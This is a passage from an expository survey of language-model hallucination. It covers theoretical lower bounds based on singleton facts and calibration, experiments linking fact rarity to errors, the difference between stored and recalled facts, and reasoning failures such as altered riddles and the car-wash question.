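$$\max_{y \in U} \Pr[y \text{ is true}] \;+\; n_O \max_{y \in U} \mathbb{E}[p(y)].$$

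Like the later proof, this one fixes the training text first and then draws the world at random. A calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly their share of the total probability, and nearly all of these statements are false. The proof has a separate term for each of two exceptions. First, the model may put its probability on an unseen statement that happens to be true. Second, it may place unseen and familiar statements in the same group, which lets it shift probability from the unseen ones to the familiar ones while staying calibrated.

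Under the regularity assumptions, both terms are tiny if true statements are rare. The factor of 300 appears when Kalai and Vempala turn the average into a guarantee that holds 99% of the time. It hardly matters for lunches, where false statements vastly outnumber true ones, but for birthdays it produces a term of $300/364$, or about 0.82. The early bound is then useless at that level of confidence unless the singleton rate is above 82%. The later theorem replaces 0.82 with $2/364$, or about 0.005, because it assumes each person's birthday is drawn independently, so a model would need thousands of separate lucky guesses to fall below the bound. However, its allowance for sample size is larger, about 0.12 at a million examples compared with 0.007.

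Kalai and Vempala also show that their bound can't be improved much. They describe a program that spreads a share of its output equal to the singleton rate evenly over all unseen statements, and the rest evenly over the facts it has seen. With the ten mentions above, each of the five known birthdays would make up 14% of its output. The program is nearly calibrated and its error rate is at most the singleton rate, but they acknowledge that it isn't a good language model. It mentions the most famous of the five people no more often than the others. The later algorithm avoids this defect because it exactly reproduces the frequencies in real writing for every question it has seen answered. However, this relies on the arbitrary-facts model's assumption that the frequencies of questions and abstentions are known.

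### Bounds based on innovation

A developer can only estimate the missing mass, because it depends on what people write in general. Das and Srivastava instead start from the innovation rate, $\hat p(U)$, which a developer can measure by generating statements and checking whether they occur in the training text.

Let $K$ be the largest number of statements that could be true and $|U|$ the number of unseen statements. Without the second part of the regularity assumption, they prove that for any $\gamma$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, with a probability of at least $1 - \gamma$,

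$$\text{err} \ge \hat p(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\gamma\,|U|}\right).$$

If there are a million unseen statements for every true one, then with 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of the statements the model generates that are not in its training data are false. This bound does not depend on the model's calibration.

A companion result holds with the higher probability $1 - K/|U|$, but guarantees only that $\text{err} \ge \hat p(U)/(K+1)$. The proof has two cases. If the model spreads its probability thinly over the unseen statements, a substantial share must go to false ones, because at most $K$ of the statements are true. If the model concentrates its probability on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

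Das and Srivastava then relate innovation back to missing mass, so that their results can be compared with the earlier ones. Kalai and Vempala had a version of their theorem that drops the assumption about how common unseen statements are, but its error term grows with the amount of training data. Once $N$ exceeds roughly $|U|/K$, that version is empty, which leaves open the possibility that a large enough training text would do away with hallucination. The new bound closes this gap. With a probability of at least $1-\gamma$,

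$$\text{err} \ge \frac{p(U)}{K+1} - \frac{1}{\gamma\,|U|} - \text{Mis}.$$

The size of the training text now affects the bound only through the missing mass. But the factor $1/(K+1)$ makes the bound very weak. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the first term is 0.00002%. This factor comes from the grouping in the definition of calibration, because a single unseen fact may share a group with up to $K$ familiar ones, and a calibrated model may then spread its probability evenly over all of them. The result therefore shows that some hallucination remains, but it is nearly useless for predicting how much. The bound in terms of the innovation rate doesn't have this weakness.

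### Objections to the assumptions

Several objections concern how closely these idealised worlds resemble real text, and Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorems, raise some of them. They point out that one fact can imply another. If a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular shop last Tuesday, she has eaten at that shop, although no text may say so. Many facts are also partly predictable. People with regular habits eat the same lunch in the same place, and a model that learns the habit will hallucinate less about them. One version of the theorem lets some unseen statements be up to $r$ times as likely as the average, with an error term that grows in proportion to $r$. Kalai and Vempala concede that $r$ becomes too large to be useful if many people have predictable eating habits. Birthdays are close to arbitrary, but birth years are partly predictable, since anyone who won a prize in 1950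 was certainly born before 1940.

They also concede that real documents, which contain many facts each, might make hallucination less likely than in their simplified world. This weakens the usual defence of the simplifications, which is that reality can only be worse. Das and Srivastava use that defence for leaving out prompts and assuming error-free data. Kalai and colleagues similarly expect more hallucinations if a fact can be phrased in several ways, though their model allows only one. These expectations are plausible, but nobody has proved them.

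Users' prompts may also differ from those in training. The error rate will be lower than the singleton rate suggests if users ask mostly about celebrities, and higher if they ask mostly about their neighbours. Kalai and Vempala add in an appendix that a prompt that already contains the relevant facts can make hallucination unnecessary, while a request to name the fifteen elves of San Salami, an invented place, may have no truthful completion.

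Another difficulty, which Das and Srivastava note, is that the framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the training text contains it. If the source is Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala say they adopted this convention to simplify the notation, and that the set of true statements could be chosen another way without changing the results. The convention does little harm for birthdays, because a guess that Wikipedia doesn't confirm is nearly always wrong, but it would do more harm for subjects in which a model can work out true statements that the source lacks.

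Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), object that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of statements, which is often unobserved. Kalai and Vempala had already said that their version of calibration may be intractable to compute. The later theorem largely answers this objection, because $\delta$ is easy to estimate. But estimating $\delta$ and counting singletons both require the training data, and Das and Srivastava observe that developers of commercial models rarely release it. Researchers outside those companies have therefore tested the theory mainly on small models that they trained themselves.

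## How often models fail on rare facts

The theorem about singletons sets only a lower limit on errors, so measuring how often models fail on rare facts requires experiments. Most researchers compare a model's accuracy on rare and common facts. This can mislead, because questions about rare facts may also be harder for other reasons. A few researchers have instead controlled how often each fact occurs in the training data, which makes it easier to tell whether rarity causes the errors.

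### Training data with more or fewer singletons

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* tests the 2023 theorem most directly. Miao and Kearns began with true statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each statement a random number of times and drew 10,000 training examples from the pool. They could set the singleton rate anywhere from about 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly the copies were distributed. They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, and had each model generate 10,000 statements.

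The share of false statements rose in a nearly straight line, from about 0% when no facts were singletons to about 50% when all were. This is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration rose as well. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect and did not check it numerically. Some of the errors also occurred because bigram models are so simple. Such a model may name an actor, then a co-star, and then a film the co-star made without that actor. Models that look further back hallucinated less.

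Next they deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to some of the training statements. This made the model overconfident about those statements but left the singleton rate unchanged. Boosting 312 statements, about 6% of the training data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and the effect was largest where singletons were common. Boosting every statement had no effect, because the extra weight cancels out when the model converts its counts into probabilities.

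Miao and Kearns repeated the experiment with two T5 and two GPT-2 models, which are small by today's standards. They trained these further on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%, and again found less hallucination when there were fewer singletons. In the smaller T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times towards the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but late repetition increased it, a reversal the theorem does not predict.

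The 40% applies to biographies the model wrote freely. When the researchers asked for a particular person's details, the repetition left accuracy roughly unchanged, while ordinary training kept improving it slowly. The repetition seems mainly to steer the model towards people it knows, which doesn't help a user who asks about someone else.

In the main comparison, the lower error rate could come from models learning the facts in the data better, as well as from fewer missing facts. Data with fewer singletons repeats most facts more often, so models have more chances to learn each one.

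### Why singletons can also lead to discoveries

Some statements absent from the training data are true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether singletons help models make correct scientific predictions. In one task, the model had to give a material's exact formula from a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of the crystal's geometry. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 copy.

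A singleton here is a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurs in only one training example. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on datasets with the same number of examples but singleton rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both models made more discoveries as the singleton rate rose. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the formulas at a rate of 0, 22.5% at 0.5 and 27.8% at 1, so most of the gain came above 0.5.

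A second task showed the same trend. The models had to predict which single edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types. The researchers counted a sequence as a singleton if no other training sequence overlapped with it by more than 150 letters.

A calibrated model must give some probability to statements absent from its training data, so the same mechanism can produce both errors and discoveries. For birthdays, nearly all such statements are false. In chemistry, known materials make some new formulas far more plausible than others, and Uzunoglu and colleagues call these plausible candidates the frontier. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, so that about 20% of a calibrated model's output is new. If half of the new output is on the frontier, and one in five frontier candidates is real, then 2% of all output is discoveries and 18% is errors.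 Both percentages would double if the singleton rate doubled.

They prove a general version of this. Suppose each frontier candidate has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, and a share $\rho$ of the model's new output falls outside the frontier. Leaving out the terms for miscalibration and sample size, the expected rate of discoveries satisfies

$$\alpha\,(1-\rho)\,\text{sr} \;\le\; \text{discovery rate} \;\le\; \beta\,\text{sr}.$$

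The theorem of 2023 leaves almost no room for discoveries, because it treats all unseen statements as equally unlikely to be true.

When Uzunoglu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the 2024 database, discoveries and hallucinations both rose with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts. On the 2025 materials, 98–99% of the model's answers were new formulas whatever the singleton rate, so as singletons increased, discoveries replaced hallucinations and errors fell. The researchers attribute this difference to the newer materials' different mix of elements.

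A higher singleton rate might increase discoveries simply because the training set covers more sets of elements. To check this, the researchers kept the training set at 10,000 examples and 5,000 element sets while varying the singleton rate from 0 to 0.4. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. The trend disappeared when they trained on the same data three or five times, which made calibration worse where singletons were common. This result also agrees with the theory.

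The link to missing mass is less certain than the experimental result. Turing's estimate applies to random samples, but these researchers chose their training examples to reach a target rate. A training set made up entirely of singletons can't be used to estimate how much of chemistry it leaves out. Miao and Kearns avoided this problem by drawing their examples at random.

### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

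In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of many trivia questions. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, since in a check of 300 questions only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer.

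Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder. People who could consult the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a second model on the remaining text. It was much less accurate than the original model on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, but about equally inaccurate on those that had had few. This is good evidence that models know common facts because of the documents about them, but it is little evidence about rare facts.

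In 2022, question sets included few obscure subjects. That year, *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of questions about both popular and obscure subjects, built from the Wikidata database. According to a summary in *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), models' memory was reliable only for the popular subjects.

Smith and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 38 newer models. They asked each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. They couldn't inspect the training data, so they used the number of publications on a topic as a stand-in for how often it appeared there. In 37 of the models, scores tended to be higher on topics with more publications. Among 16 models of known size, size accounted for 42% of the variation in scores and topic frequency for another 18%.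 Larger models also recalled papers with fewer citations. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 publications. This comparison covers only two topics and about twenty references. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between the model's scores and topic frequency was almost zero (0.02), perhaps because the model did well on most topics. Smith and colleagues stress that their study is correlational.

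Models can also be less accurate about rare subjects in longer answers. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports factuality scores for GPT-5 of 0.74–0.88 on popular subjects and 0.50–0.63 on rare ones. But the effect depends on the model and the measure. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared subjects with many and few entries in Wikidata. GPT-5.4 produced 47% of the known facts about popular subjects and 34% of those about obscure ones, but 62% of its statements about popular subjects were correct, against 69% for obscure ones. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on popular subjects by both measures. A model that makes more statements about a popular subject can make more mistakes, even if it knows more about that subject.

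None of these studies isolates facts that occur exactly once. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, could do so because the entire training text of the OLMo 2 models is public. They searched it for names that appear only once and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about the passages containing those names. For comparison, they wrote questions about frequent names and about events after the models' release.

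| Model size (parameters) | Frequent names | Names that appear once | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% | 53.6% | 33–34% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 36–38% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 44% |

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, these scores imply that the smallest model knew about 38% of the singletons and the largest about 58%. The true figures are probably lower, because the models beat the 25% expected from guessing even on later events. Ye and colleagues had removed every question about those events that any of the models could answer without seeing the options, so the options must have contained some clues. The search may also have missed names spelled differently.

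In the previous section's example of a million mentions, a model that retains half of the facts that appear only once in its training data would be wrong about 25% of the time instead of 20%.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Researchers measure retention by inserting chosen texts into the training data a set number of times. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on data in which each chosen passage appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They assigned these counts at random so that easier passages would not systematically appear more often.

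Adding a single copy of a PopQA question and its answer to the training data raised accuracy on such questions. The researchers also added biographies of invented people. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the larger model supplied a missing detail nearly 100% of the time if the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography, but it did considerably worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. Models also remembered some details of a biography better than others, so a model can retain only some of a document's facts after one exposure.

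Wei and colleagues also found that the same number of copies had less effect when they trained on more text (500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion). In the smaller models, timing had a strong effect. The finished model did not remember passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it remembered more when passages appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which each exposure to an invented fact slightly raised the probability the model assigned to it, and the gain faded unless the fact came up again. The singleton rate does not account for timing, because it counts a fact the same way whether it appeared on the first or last day of training.

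In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,048 invented facts into training data. One was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared up to 1,000 times, in varied wording. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions started at the level of guessing and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each additional exposure helped less than the one before.

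Seeing a fact in another language hardly helped. For a model with 360 million parameters, reading a fact in Arabic helped it answer in English 0.9% as much as reading the fact in English did, and vice versa. The figure for a model with 7 billion parameters was 5.9%. Gaber and colleagues then trained models on two copies of English that were identical except for the numbers assigned to the tokens, and found no transfer between them. A model can therefore do little better on a fact that is common only in another language than on one it has never seen.

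In experiments on invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), models needed about 1,000 exposures per fact to reach their full storage capacity, and 100 were enough for at least half of it. These figures describe how much a model can hold when it is nearly full. A model can still learn something from fewer exposures, so the figures are consistent with the effect of a single copy in the Hubble experiments.

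Facts a model has seen also compete for limited storage. In *The Cost of Compression* (2026), models made more errors about inserted facts as more were inserted, and they began to fail on rephrased questions before direct ones. Facts that followed from other facts needed less storage, a saving that isn't possible for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

Models recall a fact better after seeing it presented in several ways than after seeing one sentence repeated. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 2.9% of the questions correctly after learning each fact from repeated statements, and 36.8% after learning from varied examples. When given only a name, the *Hubble* models likewise did better after training on many paraphrases than on many exact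 copies.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026) found a similar limit when training models to link search queries to web addresses. After 16 exposures to each pair, a model with 0.6 billion parameters put the right address first for 67.4% of those queries, slightly more than the 64.3% for a model with 14 billion parameters after two exposures. But on new queries for the same pages, the small model's accuracy fell from 17.9% after two exposures to 14.5% after 16.

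Pretrained models also learn new facts about rare subjects poorly. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained existing models further on updated documents. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the update's subject had appeared in the original training text. The gains soon faded, even for frequent subjects. The link between frequency and learning is a correlation, unlike the results for inserted facts, because the researchers did not choose which subjects were frequent.

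### Facts that models store but can't recall

A model may give a wrong answer about a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that models had never stored from facts they had stored but couldn't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave each model the passage leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable answers on either task.

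The recall test had four questions, asked without the passage, and the model had to pass all four. Two followed the direction of the original text, such as "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?" The other two reversed it, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without writing out intermediate steps. Rare facts (those from the 20% of pages with the fewest visits) were only slightly less likely to be stored than popular ones, but were much harder to recall, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro show.

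| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled after intermediate steps | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Out of 100 rare facts, the model failed to store about five or six, and stored about 35 that it couldn't recall directly. Smaller models store fewer facts. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

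The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one test of storage but all four tests of recall. The passages may also help the model guess, although Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that seemed easy to guess. Neither problem readily explains why rare facts are so much harder to recall than popular ones, since the models took the same tests on both. A more serious limit is that every fact came from Wikipedia. Even a page with few visitors may repeat information found elsewhere, so these facts are probably more common in training text than facts that truly appear only once. The 95–98% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for obscure people's birthdays.

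The reverse questions suggest that recall is a separate problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce.

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. For names that appear once, the classifiers scored 84% on the smallest OLMo 2 model, which answered 54% of the questions correctly. The researchers interpret the model's errors as failures to retrieve stored facts. But the classifiers might instead be detecting the model's uncertainty, which they could do even if the model hadn't stored the right answer.

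*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews work with stronger evidence, in which models ranked a correct answer above the wrong ones but still failed to write it in a large number of attempts. The paper also proposes a test that gives the model only the first token of the answer and has it produce the rest. As a control, the test also supplies wrong first tokens that are about as likely.

Intermediate steps help most with facts that a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues report that, in models trained to reason, these steps recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the model could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. The questions required no chain of reasoning, so the steps probably help the model recall the fact rather than deduce it.

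The arbitrary-facts theorem doesn't cover these failures of recall. If the training text included a birthday and the model gets it wrong, the mistake is a poor-model error, even though nobody could have worked out the date. Rarity therefore contributes to both kinds of error, and a wrong date alone isn't enough to tell which kind occurred.

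## When the model is unsuited to the question

Kalai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of poor-model error. In the first, no model in the family can do the task, whatever its parameter values. In the second, some parameter values would work, but training did not find them. Better training can fix the second form, but the first requires a different kind of model.

### The best a family can do

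The Is-It-Valid problem gives a way to measure how well a family suits a task. A family contains one model for each setting $\theta$ of the parameters. As before, each model becomes a classifier by accepting the responses to which it gives a probability above a threshold, but the threshold $t$ can now take any value from 0 to 1. Let $\mathcal G$ be the set of all these classifiers, for every $\theta$ and every $t$. Then

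$$\text{opt}(\mathcal G) = \min_{g \in \mathcal G} \Pr_{x \sim D}[g(x) \ne f(x)],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of quiz questions and $f(x)$ is the correct verdict on $x$. In words, $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is the lowest misclassification rate that anyone could get out of the family, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

The general bound also holds with $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ in place of $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. For multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a cleaner result. If every question has at least $C$ choices,

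$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac1C\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal G).$$

The factor in front is 1 for two choices, 1.5 for four, and close to 2 for many. There is no term for miscalibration. If a model can't abstain, any probability it doesn't assign to the correct answer must go to wrong ones, so giving up calibration doesn't help it.

The proof picks the threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1. A model that gives a response a probability of 0.3 then accepts it 30% of the time. Half the quiz consists of correct answers, and the model rejects a correct answer exactly as often as it would have answered that question wrongly, so these mistakes contribute $\text{err}/2$. The other half consists of wrong answers, each drawn from at least $C-1$ possibilities. The model's probability of error is divided among them, so wrongly accepted answers contribute at most $\text{err}/(2(C-1))$. Together,

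$$\text{average misclassification rate} \le \frac{\text{err}}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{C-1}\right) = \frac{\text{err}}{2(1 - 1/C)}.$$

At least one threshold does as well as the average, and none can do better than $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$. Rearranging gives the bound.

### A model that looks back two words

Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues give such a model two equally frequent prompts: "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind".

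Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability $q$ after each. It is then wrong with probability $1-q$ about the woman and $q$ about the man, which averages 1/2 for every value of $q$.

The theorem gives the same figure. A classifier built from a trigram model has to return the same verdict on "her mind" after either prompt, and that verdict is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same goes for "his mind". Every classifier in the family therefore gets half the quiz wrong, so $\text{opt}(\mathcal G) = 1/2$. With $C = 2$,

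$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \tfrac12\right)\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

More training text would not lower this error, even though the word that determines the answer is in the prompt. A model that used the previous eight words would have access to it. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{32}$ different eight-word sequences, and almost none of them would appear in training. Widening the window therefore replaces an approximation error with an estimation error. Modern networks avoid this tradeoff because they can use distant words without having to learn about every sequence separately.

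Kalai and colleagues don't calculate $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ for any modern network, so for current models the bound is more a definition than a prediction. Showing that $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is small is easier, because one setting of a network's parameters that does the task reliably is enough. Errors by other models in the family must then be of the second form. The proof also covers those errors, because it applies to the classifier a particular model yields, not only to the best in the family.

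### Invented references

Invented book and article references are harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues expect few references to be singletons and suspect that the model stores them poorly, a case of model misspecification. If they are right, a model that retained everything it read would seldom invent a reference. The arbitrary-facts theorem sets only a lower limit on errors, so it allows for more than the singletons would predict, but it doesn't explain the additional ones.

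Smith and colleagues' results on scholarly references, described in the previous section, fit this suspicion. The larger of two Llama 3.1 models could recall papers with far fewer citations than the smaller one could. If both were trained on similar text, the smaller model's failures can't all come from missing data.

The argument about singletons rests on how academics publicise their work, and Kalai and colleagues did not count references in any training text. Some parts of a reference may also appear less often than others. Dozens of web pages may give a paper's title while only two or three give its page numbers. A user may also ask for ten papers on a subject that has only six, and a model with more storage still could not supply the other four. Some invented references are therefore probably arbitrary-fact errors or responses to requests with no true answer to recall, but poor storage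 seems the better explanation for well-cited papers.

### Likely and unlikely answers

A popular explanation of poor-model errors is that language models follow statistical patterns where the task calls for reasoning. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from this idea that a system trained to predict internet text would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood doesn't affect which answer is correct. They also predicted that it would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty.

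In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. In ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet, a shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6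 instead of 490.2.

The apocalypse sentence is a good example of a fluent, false answer that wasn't caused by missing information, since the prompt contained everything needed to avoid it. But GPT-4 must have done some decoding to get 13% right, because guessing what people usually write wouldn't produce an unlikely sequence of words. A person reading a smudged letter also fills in the likely word, which helps unless the letter is unusual, when it misleads them.

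The figures are now mainly of historical interest. A year later, the same researchers tested an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, such as forming acronyms from the second letters of words, where its accuracy was 99.9%, against 100% for first letters. Yet its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely, and it used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. A gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the tasks were harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order.

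McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways likelihood could affect a reasoning model. It may influence each step as the model writes it, or it may influence which line of reasoning the model chooses, because a more likely answer looks more plausible.

### Familiar riddles with a change

If a model has seen a puzzle and its solution many times, a correct answer doesn't show whether it solved the puzzle or remembered it. Researchers therefore change a detail so the remembered solution becomes wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) does this with 25 classic riddles and logic problems.

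In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, three days after Friday, so nothing needs explaining.

Each of nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six riddles each. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the originals. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from answering as if the riddle still contained a trick.

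To measure memorisation, the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is stronger evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy alone, because confusing riddles would not explain why memorisation helped with one version and hurt with the other.

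However, the models had little chance to reason, because Fascendini and colleagues asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation, and did not test the modes that let a model think at length first. Scores also differed between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% across both versions of the riddles and took most of the altered ones literally, while DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 58.5%.

### The walk to the car wash

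In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if a car wash is 50 metres away and you want to wash your car, should you walk or drive? You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. The four chatbots in the original post all recommended walking.

For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to language models, asked 53 models the question ten times each. Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive. The answer "walk" is bad advice rather than a false statement, but it implies that walking there would get the car washed.

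Correct answers can also come from poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar model chose driving in the first test, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution. In the ten repeat runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might answer "drive" only because it favours the more cautious option. One can check by asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card, where walking is fine. They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The table shows how often some of the ten models they tested chose the more demanding option, such as driving.

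| | When it was necessary | When it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The best models score close to people on these questions, although the human scores are inflated because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which raters largely agreed. Models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. When the demanding option was necessary on those questions, the ten models chose it 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose it 47% of the time.

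A further experiment shows how such an answer can come about. For seven models with downloadable weights, Li and colleagues measured $s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$ at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did this for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the models had treated the car's presence as a requirement, distance would have made no difference to the car-wash answer. What they found instead was roughly

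$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) - k,$$

with a constant $k$ between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. The need for the car lowered the preference for walking by about the same amount at every distance, and six of the seven models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving throughout, but only because it had a weak preference for walking to begin with, even for coffee 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, which had a shorter distance and asked for reasons, the same model said "drive" once in ten runs.

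These measurements concern answers given immediately, and writing out a few steps first can change the outcome. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. Its success rate on the car-wash question rose from 0% to 85% in 20 trials per condition. Describing the user's car and where it was parked raised the rate only to 30%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions produced 100 correct answers out of 100 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. When the instructions were placed inside long prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the success rate fell to between 0% and 30%.

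Li and colleagues had less success with prompts of this sort. Only one of twelve comparisons on their paired questions showed a reliable improvement, and it was small. The two sets of results are compatible, because the models in Li and colleagues' test already caught most of the requirements, and their remaining mistakes came mainly from applying requirements where none existed. Asking a model to look harder for requirements is unlikely to fix mistakes of that kind.

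Newer models also fail on questions written to trip them up. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models on 1,145 requests that contain an impossible premise among distracting numbers, such as plans to carry water in a slotted spoon or to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to make a plan in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models in fewer than 30%. These rates don't indicate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote requests until a strong model failed on them and kept the versions that it failed.

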